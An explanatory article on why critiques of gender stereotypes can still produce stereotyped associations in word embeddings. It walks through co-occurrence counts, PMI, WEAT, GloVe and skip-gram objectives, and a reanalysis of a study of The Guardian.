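# Why critiques of gender stereotypes can produce stereotyped associations in word embedding models

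## Word embeddings, gender associations and how they are measured

A word embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word. A program computes the vector from the words that appear near that word in a large body of text (a corpus), so words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. Search engines, recommendation systems and other language software use these vectors. Researchers also use them to study the texts themselves, for instance to find out which words tend to appear near "women" and which near "men". The sentence "The idea that women are prone to hysteria is a myth" rejects a stereotype, but a program that only uses which words appear near each other can still learn from it to associate "women" with "hysteria".

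Leavy, Meaney and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Learning Data Sets*, examined ten years of articles from The Guardian and concluded that critiques of gender stereotypes could produce stereotyped associations in an embedding. For example, the 2018 articles paired "female" with "hysteria" and "fragility", and "male" with "privilege". They thought these pairings need not reflect any bias by the journalists.

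### From neighbouring words to vectors

Word embeddings are based on an observation linguists made in the 1950s, that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word, but reads that ongchoi is delicious with garlic and goes well over rice, will guess that it is a leafy green if they have seen spinach and chard described in similar ways. A program can make the same connection just by counting the words that appear near each of these names.

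For each word in the text, the program counts as neighbours all the words within a fixed distance, called the context window. With four words on each side, the neighbours of "women" in the sentence above are "the", "idea", "that", "are", "prone", "to" and "hysteria". "Myth" is seven words away, so it isn't counted. Windows usually run from one to ten words on each side, and their size affects what kind of words end up close together. Jurafsky and Martin cite an experiment with "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. With two words on each side, the closest words were other fictional schools, and with five they were "Dumbledore", "Malfoy" and other words from the same books. Widening the window tends to shift the closest words from ones that could replace each other to ones from the same topic.

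Each appearance of two words inside one window is a co-occurrence. In the simplest kind of embedding, the vector for a word is just its row of co-occurrence counts. In counts from Wikipedia that Jurafsky and Martin print, "information" occurs 5 times near "pie" and 3,325 times near "computer". For "digital" the two counts are 5 and 1,670, and for "cherry" they are 442 and 2. With only these two context words, every word is a point on a sheet of graph paper, and one can draw an arrow to it from the corner where both counts are zero. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two such arrows point the same way:

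cos(v, w) = (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂) / (|v| × |w|), where |v| = √(v₁² + v₂²) is the length of the arrow.

For "digital" and "information", the numerator is 5 × 5 + 1,670 × 3,325, and dividing it by the product of the two vectors' lengths gives almost exactly 1. For "cherry" and "information", the numerator is 442 × 5 + 2 × 3,325 = 8,860, and the result is about 0.006. The vector for "information" is twice as long as the one for "digital" because "information" appears more often near "computer", but dividing by length removes that difference. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Raw counts are never negative, so their cosines stay between 0 and 1. Most real embeddings also contain negative numbers, so their cosines can go down to −1.

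Those vectors are also far shorter than a row of counts for a whole vocabulary. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe reduce the neighbourhood of each word to between 50 and 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning of its own. Each word gets one vector for the entire corpus, so the vector for "women" reflects every sentence that contains the word, whatever the writer meant by it. Contextual models such as BERT instead represent a word differently in each sentence.

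Researchers call the closeness of two word vectors an association. It can arise because the words tend to appear near each other, as "wrote" and "book" do, or because they have similar neighbours, as "wrote" and "said" do, even though such words need not appear together. Cosine similarity between word vectors mainly reflects similar neighbours. But words that often appear together also share many neighbours, so a sentence containing both "women" and "hysteria" can help bring their vectors closer.

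### The Word Embedding Association Test

It is hard to tell whether a single cosine, such as 0.1 between "women" and "emotional", is high, so researchers usually compare it with others. The best-known comparison is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). In their 2017 paper *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts.

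WEAT needs two sets of target words, X and Y (say, male and female names), and two sets of attribute words, A and B (say, career words and family words). For any one word w, the association score is

s(w, A, B) = mean cosine of w with the words in A − mean cosine of w with the words in B.

The differential association of the two target sets is the sum of these scores over X minus the sum over Y. To see whether chance could explain it, one shuffles the target words into two new halves, many times over, and counts how often the shuffled difference comes out larger than the real one. The effect size puts the difference on a common scale:

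d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words in X and Y.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation*, work through a small example. "He" has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 with the two words in A, and 0.2 and 0.1 with the two in B, so its score is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. "Man" scores 0.3, "woman" −0.6 and "she" −0.3. The male average is 0.4 and the female average is −0.45. Dividing the difference, 0.85, by the standard deviation of the four scores gives an effect size (d) of about 1.9, close to the maximum of 2 for target sets of equal size.

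Caliskan and colleagues ran WEAT on ready-made GloVe vectors, trained on 840 billion words of web text with a ten-word window. They first tested a harmless association and found flowers closer than insects to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words (1.81, from eight names and eight attribute words on each side). Male words were more strongly associated with mathematics and female words with the arts (1.06), and the split between science and the arts was similar (1.24). Every association they took from the human test appeared in the vectors. They warned against comparing the effect sizes with those from the human test, since the "subjects" of WEAT are words and not people.

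They also found that, across 50 occupations in the United States, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and female words correlated at 0.90 with women's share of its workers in 2015. An association can therefore match a prejudice, the labour market, or both, and the cosine alone does not show which.

### How far to trust a score

The result of such a test can depend heavily on which words researchers choose. In *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020) tested whether 320 names of professions leaned male or female, using ten pairs of gender words in turn, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father". On the association score used in WEAT, only about a quarter of the professions leaned the same way for all ten pairs. With "she" and "he", "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female, which is unlikely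 to reflect a real difference in society's stereotypes. However, Zhang and colleagues used a single word for each gender, while a full WEAT averages over sets of words, so its results should be somewhat more stable.

Zhang and colleagues also challenge the field's most famous example, the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". To complete an analogy, one subtracts the vector for "man" from that for "computer programmer", adds "woman" and looks for the nearest word. But the vectors for "man" and "woman" are very close (a cosine of 0.77), so the result stays near "computer programmer" and the answer will be a word that was already nearby, as "homemaker" was, for whatever reason. They point out that the same method gives "man is to apple as woman is to apples".

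Technical settings also affect bias scores. In *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) studied a related score, which averages how far supposedly neutral words lean along the gender direction. This is the line in an embedding along which words such as "she" and "he" differ. The score shrank as they gave the vectors more dimensions, and it varied more with the number of dimensions than with the choice of corpus. Twitter and Wikipedia even swapped places in the ranking. The researchers attribute the shrinkage to cosines between arbitrary words falling towards zero in longer vectors. WEAT divides by the spread of its own scores, so an even shrinkage would cancel out. Raw cosines are not scaled this way, so comparing them across two embeddings makes sense only if the settings were the same.

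Short word lists can also produce a large effect size by chance. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak simulated an unbiased embedding with eight target words and eight attribute words on each side, drawing every cosine at random around zero. They deliberately chose an unusual draw, with an effect size of 1.27, and examined its raw cosines. The two groups of target words hardly differed. For the A attribute words, the 95% confidence interval for the gap ran from 0.005 to 0.061, and for the B words it included zero. The effect size looks large because the formula averages the cosines for each word and then divides by the spread of those averages, which is much smaller than the spread of the cosines themselves.

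They add that about 38% of 10,000 such simulations gave a score at least as extreme. That figure looks too high. With independent draws and lists of this length, the formula above should give a score of 1.27 or more, in either direction, roughly one time in a hundred. The objection to averaging doesn't depend on this figure. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak reanalysed word lists for gender, religion and race from earlier research, using a model that kept the variation among individual cosines. The uncertainty was wide, and lists that short usually gave no strong reason to claim a systematic bias.

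Embeddings do still contain gender associations. Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) measured them in more than 65 million words of children's and adults' conversation, books, films and television, and found gender stereotypes consistently across these sources. A pattern found in many corpora is more trustworthy than a single score from one word list or one striking pair of words.

### When is an association a stereotype?

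Charlesworth and colleagues define stereotypes as associations between social groups and attributes that are widely shared within a society. By that definition, an embedding measures stereotypes almost directly. A narrower definition suits the present question better, in which a gender stereotype is a widely held belief that a trait or role belongs to women or to men. Only people hold beliefs, so an association in an embedding is not itself a stereotype in this sense. It may result from one, but it can also have other causes, and the dispute over critiques is about those other causes.

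Devinney (2025), in *Power(ful) Associations*, argues that "stereotypical association" is too coarse a category for research on language software. Researchers tend to treat stereotypical associations as harmful and all others as fine, and Devinney counts WEAT among the methods that define bias this way. Devinney draws instead on Richard Dyer and Stuart Hall, who wrote about culture and media. In Hall's account, a stereotype reduces a group to a few exaggerated traits, separates the normal from the abnormal, and fixes the border between them as if it were natural. Hall is describing what people do with an association, and pairing a group with a trait is only part of that.

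One of Devinney's examples comes from StereoSet, a collection of test sentences, which labels "soft" stereotypical and "determined" anti-stereotypical in "Girls tend to be more … than boys". Devinney objects that "determined" belongs to another stereotype, the woman who must excel at everything, and that people apply "soft" mostly to white and East Asian women, while the usual stereotype of Black women is that they are strong or angry. This is an opinion paper with no measurements, so it doesn't show how often such labels are wrong. But the argument also applies to word vectors, because a high cosine doesn't distinguish a stereotype from other kinds of association. "Women" and "hysteria" can be close because of an old stereotype, while "women" and "assault" can be close mostly because of something that people do to women, although a reader could build a stereotype on that too, of women as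 natural victims.

### Four kinds of sentence

Writers have at least four quite different reasons to put "women" within a few words of "hysteria" or "assault". The examples are invented.

| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Endorsement of a stereotype | "Women are prone to hysteria." |
| Critique of a stereotype | "The idea that women are prone to hysteria is a myth." |
| Report of harm | "Two women reported an assault near the station." |
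| Statistic | "According to the survey, women experience sexual assault more often than men." |

Here, a critique is text that names a stereotype or an injustice in order to reject it. A report of harm describes what someone did to someone else, whether or not the writer argues anything. In all four sentences, the two words are no more than four words apart. In the statistic, "men" is also within four words of "assault". WEAT compares associations with women to associations with men, so a sentence that names both may do little to the difference between them.

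Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word, which means saying something with it, and mentioning it, which means talking about the word itself or about what somebody said with it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, give the examples "Bananas have a peel", which uses the word "bananas", and "'Bananas' has 7 letters", which mentions it. Similarly, someone who critiques a stereotype by writing that female hysteria is a myth mentions the claim that women are prone to hysteria without making it.

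Mentioning a claim generally means repeating its words. Gligorić and colleagues collected 1,826 pairs of a hateful or false statement and a reply that argues against it. The longest run of words shared by a reply and the statement it answered averaged 3.4 words. In one pair, somebody complains about women in political debate and calls feminism a divisive force in society. The reply defends feminism but repeats that phrase almost word for word. People writing online often leave out the quotation marks that would show they are mentioning a claim.

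Use and mention do not correspond exactly to the four kinds, however. The report of harm and the statistic both use "assault" in its ordinary sense without endorsing anything. A critic can also contradict a stereotype by using words rather than mentioning them, as in "Women are no more prone to hysteria than men". Articles also mix the kinds. A columnist who writes against victim-blaming may open by describing an assault, cite a survey and quote the prejudice at length before answering it, and all of those sentences contribute to the same vector for "women".

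## Why co-occurrence counts cannot tell a critique from an endorsement

Before a program can compute any vectors, it has to turn the text into pairs of neighbouring words. GloVe does this in a separate step, which Stanford NLP, the group behind GloVe, describes as a single pass through the corpus that fills a table of co-occurrence counts. The training code then works only from that table, so it can't use anything the counts leave out.

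A co-occurrence table doesn't record grammar. It records how often two words appeared near each other and, usually, how near. In *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015) explain that GloVe counts a neighbour three words away as a third of a co-occurrence, while word2vec lowers the count in equal steps towards the edge of the window. They describe both methods as "essentially bag-of-words models". In the sentence "Men, not women, are prone to hysteria", "women" is four words from "hysteria" and "men" is six. GloVe therefore adds a quarter of a co-occurrence for "women" and a sixth for "men", although the writer attributes hysteria to men. With a window of four words, "men" and "hysteria" wouldn't count as neighbours.

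### Pointwise mutual information

Common words appear near almost everything, so raw counts say little about which words belong together. The usual correction is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words co-occur than chance predicts. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, give the formula for estimating it from a corpus:

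PMI(w, c) = log [ #(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c)) ]

Here #(w, c) is the number of pairs of the words w and c, #(w) and #(c) are the numbers of pairs that contain each word, and |D| is the total number of pairs. If words were paired at random, w and c would occur together about #(w) × #(c) / |D| times. PMI is 0 when the actual count equals this expected count. With base-2 logarithms, as in the examples below, PMI rises by 1 whenever the ratio of the actual to the expected count doubles.

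Suppose a small corpus yields 100,000 word pairs. "Women" and "men" each occur in 1,000 pairs, "assault" occurs in 500, and each gender word is paired with "assault" 5 times, as expected by chance (1,000 × 500 / 100,000 = 5). Several newspaper articles condemning assaults on women then add 35 more pairs of "women" and "assault".

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of "women" and "assault" | 5 | 40 |
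| Pairs of "men" and "assault" | 5 | 5 |
| All pairs with "women" | 1,000 | 1,035 |
| All pairs with "men" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All pairs with "assault" | 500 | 535 |
| All pairs | 100,000 | 100,035 |
| PMI of "women" and "assault" | 0 | 2.85 |
| PMI of "men" and "assault" | 0 | −0.10 |

"Women" now co-occurs with "assault" about seven times as often as chance predicts. The figure for "men" falls slightly because "assault" has become a more common word, even though nobody has written anything new about men. The table would be the same if the 35 pairs had come from columnists who excused the assaults, or from police reports that expressed no opinion.

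Real sentences would also add pairs with other words, which would weaken the effect slightly. If each of the 35 pairs came from a nine-word sentence in which all the words counted as neighbours, the PMI would be about 2.0 for women and −0.6 for men.

Rare words need far fewer articles. If "hysteria" occurred in only 10 of the 100,000 pairs, chance would predict 0.1 co-occurrences with "women", and a single sentence containing both would produce a PMI of 3.32. Levy and colleagues call this bias towards rare words a well-known shortcoming of PMI. It matters here because few newspaper writers today would call women hysterical in earnest, so critiques and histories of the idea may supply most of the sentences containing both words. Embedding programs reduce the problem by usually dropping the rarest words, and word2vec also treats rare neighbours as somewhat more common than they are, which lowers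 their PMI.

A person who reads a critique has more information than co-occurrence counts provide. Caliskan and Lewis, in *Social biases in word embeddings and their relation to human cognition*, distinguish between conveying a stereotype through an explicit statement, such as "Men make better scientists than women", and conveying it through the co-occurrence of words across a large amount of text. In a critique, the writer explicitly rejects a link but still repeats it by placing the linked words near each other.

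### What GloVe and skip-gram do with the counts

Training might in principle recover something that PMI misses, so it is worth looking at what the programs actually optimise. GloVe looks for the vectors that make the following sum as small as possible, in the notation of Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*:

J = Σᵢ Σⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

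The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j in the vocabulary.

- Xᵢⱼ is the entry in the co-occurrence table for the two words.
- wᵢ is the vector for word i, and uⱼ is a second kind of vector, which represents word j in its role as a neighbour.
- wᵢ · uⱼ is their dot product, which is the numerator of the cosine formula.
- bᵢ and cⱼ are single numbers that mostly absorb how common each word is.
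- f(Xᵢⱼ) sets how much an error on this pair matters. In the original settings it is (Xᵢⱼ / 100)^0.75 for counts below 100, and 1 for anything higher.

The bracket is the gap between the model's prediction and the logarithm of the actual count, X, which is the only input from the text. When the count for "women" and "assault" rises from 5 to 40, the target rises from 1.6 to 3.7 (in natural logarithms), and the weight f rises from 0.11 to 0.50, so an error of the same size counts nearly five times as much. The program could fit the higher target by raising b for "women" or c for "assault", but each of these also affects the predictions for thousands of other pairs, so most of the change has to come from the dot product.

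The other common method, skip-gram, is the version of word2vec that Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, extended with a shortcut called negative sampling. For every real pair in the text, the program also draws k random words as false neighbours. It then adjusts the vectors so that real pairs get high dot products and false pairs low ones. For one real pair of a word w and a neighbour c, it tries to maximise

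log σ(w · c) + k × E[log σ(−w · c_N)]

where c_N is a random false neighbour, E means the average over such draws, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 false neighbours for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones.

This formula doesn't mention PMI, and for a while nobody knew exactly what skip-gram was learning. Levy and Goldberg worked it out by collecting all the terms that involve one particular pair. The pair turns up #(w, c) times as a real one and, on average, k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| times as a false one. Its part of the objective is therefore

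#(w, c) × log σ(w · c) + k × (#(w) × #(c) / |D|) × log σ(−w · c).

Setting the derivative to zero shows that this is largest when σ(w · c) equals the share of real appearances among all appearances of the pair. Take k = 1 in the assault example. Before the articles, "women" and "assault" turn up 5 times as a real pair and 5 times as a false one. The share is a half, and the dot product is 0. Afterwards there are 40 real appearances and about 5.5 false ones, so the share is 0.88 and the dot product has to rise to match. In general, the best value is

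w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k.

Skip-gram implicitly factorises a large matrix containing the PMI of every word with every neighbour, minus log k. This means it fits two much smaller matrices, one of word vectors and one of neighbour vectors, whose dot products approximate the large matrix, without ever constructing the large one. Since log k is the same in every cell, it doesn't affect a comparison between women and men. Levy and colleagues point out that GloVe would also factorise a shifted PMI matrix, almost exactly, if its b and c were fixed at the logarithms of the word counts. GloVe learns these numbers instead, so its link to PMI is looser.

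The result is exact only if the vectors have enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table, and real ones don't. Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. With k = 1, it missed the best possible value of its objective by 29% at 500 dimensions and by 7% at 1,000. When skip-gram can't fit everything, it fits frequent pairs better than rare ones. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that the compressed vectors retain the strongest patterns in a table very similar to the PMI matrix. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) adds that more dimensions bring in progressively finer patterns. Compression therefore loses detail from the PMI table but can't add the writer's opinion, because learning in these models depends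 "exclusively", as Karkada and colleagues write, on how often pairs of words co-occur.

*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) reports that gender scores based on skip-gram and GloVe vectors tend to lean male for frequent words, and that the scores still depend on frequency when the words of the corpus are in random order. A wave of articles using a word could therefore shift its score slightly just by making it more common. Scores computed directly from PMI didn't have this problem.

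### Critiques that weaken a stereotype

By the same arithmetic, a critique can also weaken a stereotyped association. Suppose that in the earlier corpus of 100,000 pairs, with "women" and "men" in 1,000 each, "astronomy" occurs in 500 pairs, 2 of them with "women" and 10 with "men". The PMI is −1.32 for women and 1.00 for men, a gap of 2.32. Articles protesting against the exclusion of women from astronomy then add five pairs of "women" and "astronomy". The PMI for women rises to 0.46, the PMI for men falls to 0.99, and the gap shrinks to about 0.52.

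Valentini, Rosati and Blasi (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, propose this gap as a measure of gender bias, partly because it is easy to interpret. The overall frequency of "astronomy" cancels out, leaving the logarithm of a ratio between two rates. Before the protests, "astronomy" makes up 10 in 1,000 of the neighbours of "men" and 2 in 1,000 of those of "women", a ratio of 5. After the protests, the ratio is 1.44. Valentini and colleagues also show that an odds ratio approximates the measure, so one can calculate a margin of error. The invented counts before the protests include only a dozen co-occurrences, so the usual 95% interval for the odds ratio is wide, from about 1.1 to 23.

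The writers in both examples object to how society treats women, yet one set of articles creates a gap and the other nearly closes one. Brunet and colleagues found a real example of the second effect in a New York Times article about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy, which weakened the association of science with men. The effect depends on which words the critique puts near each other. Some stereotypes attach a trait to women, such as hysteria, and it is hard to reject them without putting "women" next to the trait again. Others treat something, such as astronomy, as not for women, and a protest against them puts "women" next to a word it seldom appears with. A single article can do both, since one about women in astronomy is likely to put "women" near "telescope" and also near "excluded" and "underpaid".

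A critic can also compare the sexes, as in "Women are no more prone to hysteria than men". If "hysteria" starts with 10 "women" pairs and 2 "men" pairs, five such sentences bring the counts to 15 and 7, and the gap falls from 2.32 to 1.10. This requires a window of at least six words, because "hysteria" is six words from "women" and two from "men". With a window of five, the program would count only the pair with "men".

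### Associations between words that never meet

PMI measures first-order association, the tendency of two words to appear near each other. Levy and Goldberg's result links PMI to the dot product between the vector for "women" as a word and the vector for "assault" as a neighbour, but most users of word2vec discard the neighbour vectors. The cosine between the remaining word vectors mainly reflects second-order association, the tendency of two words to share neighbours. GloVe's developers proposed adding each word's two vectors together, and Levy and colleagues show that the cosine between these sums reflects both first-order and second-order association.

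A critique can strengthen the association between two words even if it contains only one of them. In an article that never uses the word "hysteria", a historian might attack Victorian doctors for describing women as "nervous", "irrational" and "delicate". If other articles use those adjectives near "hysteria", the vectors for "women" and "hysteria" still move closer together.

Skip-gram can pick up even longer chains. In *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019) invented word pairs in which ten target words had no neighbours in common, but their neighbours did. They call this second-order co-occurrence, though it is one step beyond second-order association as defined above. With vectors of plain PMI values, the ten words had an average cosine of 0, as if they were unrelated. With skip-gram, the average was 1,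 as if they were all the same word, compared with 0.21 for words that had no overlap even at this distance. This happens because similar neighbours get similar neighbour vectors, which then pull the target words' vectors in the same direction. Real text is much messier than these pairs, so the experiment shows that skip-gram can pick up such chains but doesn't measure how much they matter in a newspaper.

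Some evidence suggests that indirect links matter in practice. Brunet and colleagues looked for the New York Times articles that most influenced how strongly an embedding associated science with men and the arts with women. Some of the most influential articles contained gender words from the test but only synonyms for its science or arts words. Karkada and colleagues studied the names of the months, which form a circle in calendar order in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. When they removed every sentence containing two months, the circle remained in embeddings with a moderate number of dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year. If other words support gender associations in the same way, a few critiques would change a long-established association very little, but would have more effect on one that few other words support.

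### What happens to "not"

The plainest way to reject a claim is to negate it, and word2vec discards most of the negations before training starts. Mikolov and colleagues wanted to spend less time on very frequent words such as "the", which appear near nearly everything and so reveal little about their neighbours. Their program deletes each occurrence of a word with probability

1 − √(t / f)

where f is the word's share of the text and t is a threshold, typically around 0.00001. If "not" makes up 0.5% of a corpus (an assumed figure), the square root is 0.045, and the program deletes about 95.5% of its occurrences. Many content words lose some too. At an assumed 0.03% of the text, "women" would lose about 82%, while a word as rare as "hysteria" would probably keep them all. The deletions hardly affect PMI, since they reduce the count for the word and the counts for its pairs in the same proportion.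 But they do leave "not" with much less weight in training than its frequency would give it.

GloVe has no such step, so every "not" goes into its table as an ordinary neighbouring word. People use "not" with almost any subject, so its PMI with both "women" and "hysteria" is likely to be near zero. Word order can't help either; Mikolov and colleagues call "indifference to word order" an inherent limitation of word vectors. The table has cells only for pairs of words, such as "women" and "hysteria" or "not" and "hysteria", so it can't record that "not", "women" and "hysteria" all appeared in the same sentence.

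Mikolov and colleagues also merge some frequent phrases, such as "New York Times", into single units with their own vectors. Merging "not hysterical" would preserve the negation, but their score for choosing phrases divides the phrase's count by the counts of both its words, so a phrase containing a word as common as "not" will rarely qualify. "Female hysteria" is more likely to qualify, and if a newspaper used it often enough, it could become a single unit. Those mentions would then no longer pair "female" with "hysteria".

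The program deletes frequent words before it forms the pairs, so the window reaches further into the sentence. "The idea that women are prone to hysteria is a myth" may shrink to "idea women prone hysteria myth", which puts "myth" three words from "women" instead of seven. The deletion removes most uses of "not", but it helps critics slightly because it can bring other words of rejection inside the window.

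All this follows from the design of the programs. Neither Mikolov and colleagues nor Levy and colleagues tested it directly by training vectors on two versions of the same text, one with the negations and one without.

### How much of the writer's stance survives

Embeddings can contain some trace of stance, because critics use words that other writers don't, such as "myth", "sexist" and "debunked". In the assault example, critics and apologists produced identical PMIs for "women" and "assault", but the two tables would differ for other pairs of words. If most articles that mentioned hysteria were critiques, "hysteria" and "myth" would have a high PMI, and someone who listed the words closest to "hysteria" might well guess that the writers were sceptical.

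This trace doesn't cancel the association, though. A test that compares how close "women" and "men" are to words such as "hysteria" and "fragility" doesn't measure how close those words are to "myth". The trace can even strengthen the association, because a critique gives "women" and "hysteria" another shared neighbour, "myth".

It is also ambiguous, since the counts don't show which claim the writer called a myth. Here are two tiny invented corpora.

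| Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|
| Women's hysteria is a myth. | Women's hysteria is a fact. |
| Women's courage is a fact. | Women's courage is a myth. |
| Men's hysteria is a fact. | Men's hysteria is a myth. |
| Men's courage is a myth. | Men's courage is a fact. |

The two writers disagree about everything, yet every pair of words occurs equally often and at the same distance in both corpora. For example, "women's" is next to "hysteria" once in each, and "hysteria" is three words from "myth" once in each. The co-occurrence tables are identical, so GloVe or skip-gram would learn the same vectors from both, apart from random variation between training runs. No calculation on the vectors could reveal which writer thinks women are hysterical. Real newspapers aren't so balanced, so their co-occurrence counts keep some trace of stance, but a method that depends on imbalance can't reliably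 recover it.

Another version of word2vec adds up the vectors of all the neighbouring words and predicts the missing word from the total. This combines "hysteria" and "myth", but "myth" adds the same vector to the sum whichever words are beside it, so it can't reverse the effect of "hysteria" in particular.

A model with one vector per word could separate critiques from other uses if someone edited the text first, for example by replacing "hysteria" with a separate label wherever a writer mentions the idea to reject it. The label would get its own vector, and the vector for "hysteria" would reflect only the word's other uses. But finding the critiques requires a person or program that can interpret whole sentences. Contextual models at least take the whole sentence as input, including words such as "not".

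## What embeddings of The Guardian show, and what else could explain it

Leavy and colleagues looked for ways to detect gender bias in text before anyone trains a search engine or recommendation system on it. They drew on feminist research on language for a list of warning signs, such as how rarely women appear, phrases like "female lawyer" that present a woman as an exception, and negative or stereotypical associations. They searched for these signs in every article The Guardian published online from 2009 to 2018. The comparison was 16,426 volumes of 19th-century fiction from the British Library, chosen because scholars had already documented many gender stereotypes in novels of that period. Leavy and colleagues reported their idea about critiques as an "intriguing finding" from this work and didn't design a test of it.

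### Counting pronouns and phrases

Several of the study's results don't involve vectors. Female pronouns made up 20% of the gendered pronouns in The Guardian in 2009 and 30% in 2018. Their share was larger in the Victorian novels, so by this measure alone the newspaper looks more biased. Leavy and colleagues took this as a reason to look at the meaning of the texts too.

They also collected the words that follow "female" and "male". In 2009, The Guardian wrote of female "empowerment", "power" and "talent", and of male "dominance" and "violence". By 2018, the list of characteristics after "female" had grown to 92 different words, many of them common in feminist writing, such as "solidarity", "objectification" and "gaze". Female "hysteria" and "fragility" come from this list, so they are phrases that a program found in the text and were not measured with an embedding.

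Phrases affect embeddings because adjacent words are neighbours in any window. But Leavy and colleagues don't report the cosine between "female" and "hysteria" or how often the phrase "female hysteria" occurred. The phrase was probably rare. They print 49 of the 92 words, and neither "hysteria" nor "fragility" is among them. The printed words fall into alphabetical runs, as they would in a list sorted by frequency with many ties, so the missing words are probably the rarest. A few uses of "female hysteria" could still affect an embedding, because PMI is sensitive to rare words. However, newspapers also write about mass hysteria, or hysteria over a football match, and those uses pull the vector for "hysteria" in other directions.

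The extraction was also fairly crude. The "characteristics" extracted after "female" include "senior", "state" and "hereditary", which look like the beginnings of longer phrases, such as "female senior managers".

The associations of women with "hysteria" and men with "privilege" can both come from feminist criticism, but only the second matches the critic's own opinion. Someone who writes about female hysteria today is usually mentioning an idea that other people held, while someone who writes about male privilege is usually saying that men have advantages they haven't earned. Leavy and colleagues don't quote the sentences behind these associations, so it is hard to check either reading. For example, a review of a play set in a Victorian asylum could contain "female hysteria" without criticising anybody.

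The phrases for occupations also changed. In 2009, The Guardian mostly used "male" for jobs that both sexes do or that women usually do, as in "male nurse". By 2018 it also used "male" for doctors, footballers and executives, and it specified women's gender more often. Leavy and colleagues suggest that debates about equality at work may have caused this, since an article about unequal pay might well use the phrase "male doctors". That is plausible, but they didn't check the articles to confirm it.

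### The words nearest to women and men

Leavy and colleagues took lists of words for emotion, family, action and "vice" (moral failings and misfortunes) from the General Inquirer, a set of dictionaries that sorts English words into categories. They measured the cosine similarity between the vectors for these words and the vectors for words that refer to women and men. They used a 100-dimensional continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) model, the version of word2vec that predicts a missing word from its neighbours. They describe the training only for the novels, and don't give the settings for The Guardian or the amount of text from each year.

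In The Guardian, the emotion words don't show the old stereotype that women are the emotional sex. Their average cosine was 0.078 with "women" and 0.089 with "men", which the researchers call almost equal. In the novels, it was 0.101 with "women" and 0.056 with "men". If critiques had brought the stereotype back, we would expect the emotion words in The Guardian to be closer to "women" than to "men". Perhaps there were too few such critiques, or other articles outweighed them.

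The vice and action words offer more support for the idea that critiques affect the embeddings. For 2009 and 2018, Leavy and colleagues list about 20 words from each category that lie nearest to women and about 20 nearest to men. The table below shows which words about harm or unfair treatment appear on one or both lists.

| Word | Women, 2009 | Women, 2018 | Men, 2009 | Men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
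| violence | yes | yes | no | no |
| abuse | yes | yes | no | no |
| discrimination | yes | yes | no | no |
| molest | yes | no | no | no |
| harass | no | yes | no | no |
| trauma | no | yes | no | no |
| assault | no | yes | no | yes |
| humiliate | no | yes | no | yes |
| murder | yes | no | yes | no |
| killer | no | no | yes | yes |
| stab | no | no | yes | yes |

The researchers say that the vice words for women reflect public discussion of sexual violence. "Harass", "trauma" and "assault" first appear in 2018, soon after the #MeToo campaign against sexual harassment and assault spread online in October 2017. But "violence", "abuse" and "discrimination" were already associated with women in 2009.

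Critiques may have been less common in 2009. *#MeToo, popular feminism and the news* (De Benedictis, Orgad and Rottenberg, 2019) summarises research by Kaitlynn Mendes that found substantially less coverage of feminism in British and American newspapers in 2008 than from 1968 to 1982. The Guardian may have been an exception, and articles can condemn violence against women without discussing feminism. Still, the words from 2009 suggest that an association between women and violence can form without a wave of feminist journalism.

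The lists also don't show which gender a word is closer to, because each contains the words nearest to one gender and, unlike WEAT, doesn't subtract their closeness to the other. "Assault" could be much closer to women than to men in 2018, or the reverse. Of the 20 action words nearest to women in 2009, seven were also among the 20 nearest to men, including "nurse", "driver" and "murder". The vice lists draw only from a dictionary of vices and misfortunes, so their words would be unpleasant even if hundreds of pleasant words were closer to women.

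Small differences between two years may also be accidents of training. Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022), in *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, collected 520,798 articles from 47 American news outlets and trained word2vec separately on the liberal, neutral and conservative ones. They then compared the cosines with people's judgements of how similar pairs of words are. The correlation was close to zero for all three groups, even though the liberal one had more than 285,000 articles. Word2vec usually does much better on such tests with less text, so there may have been a fault in their setup. The Guardian lists, by contrast, contain many words that plainly belong together.

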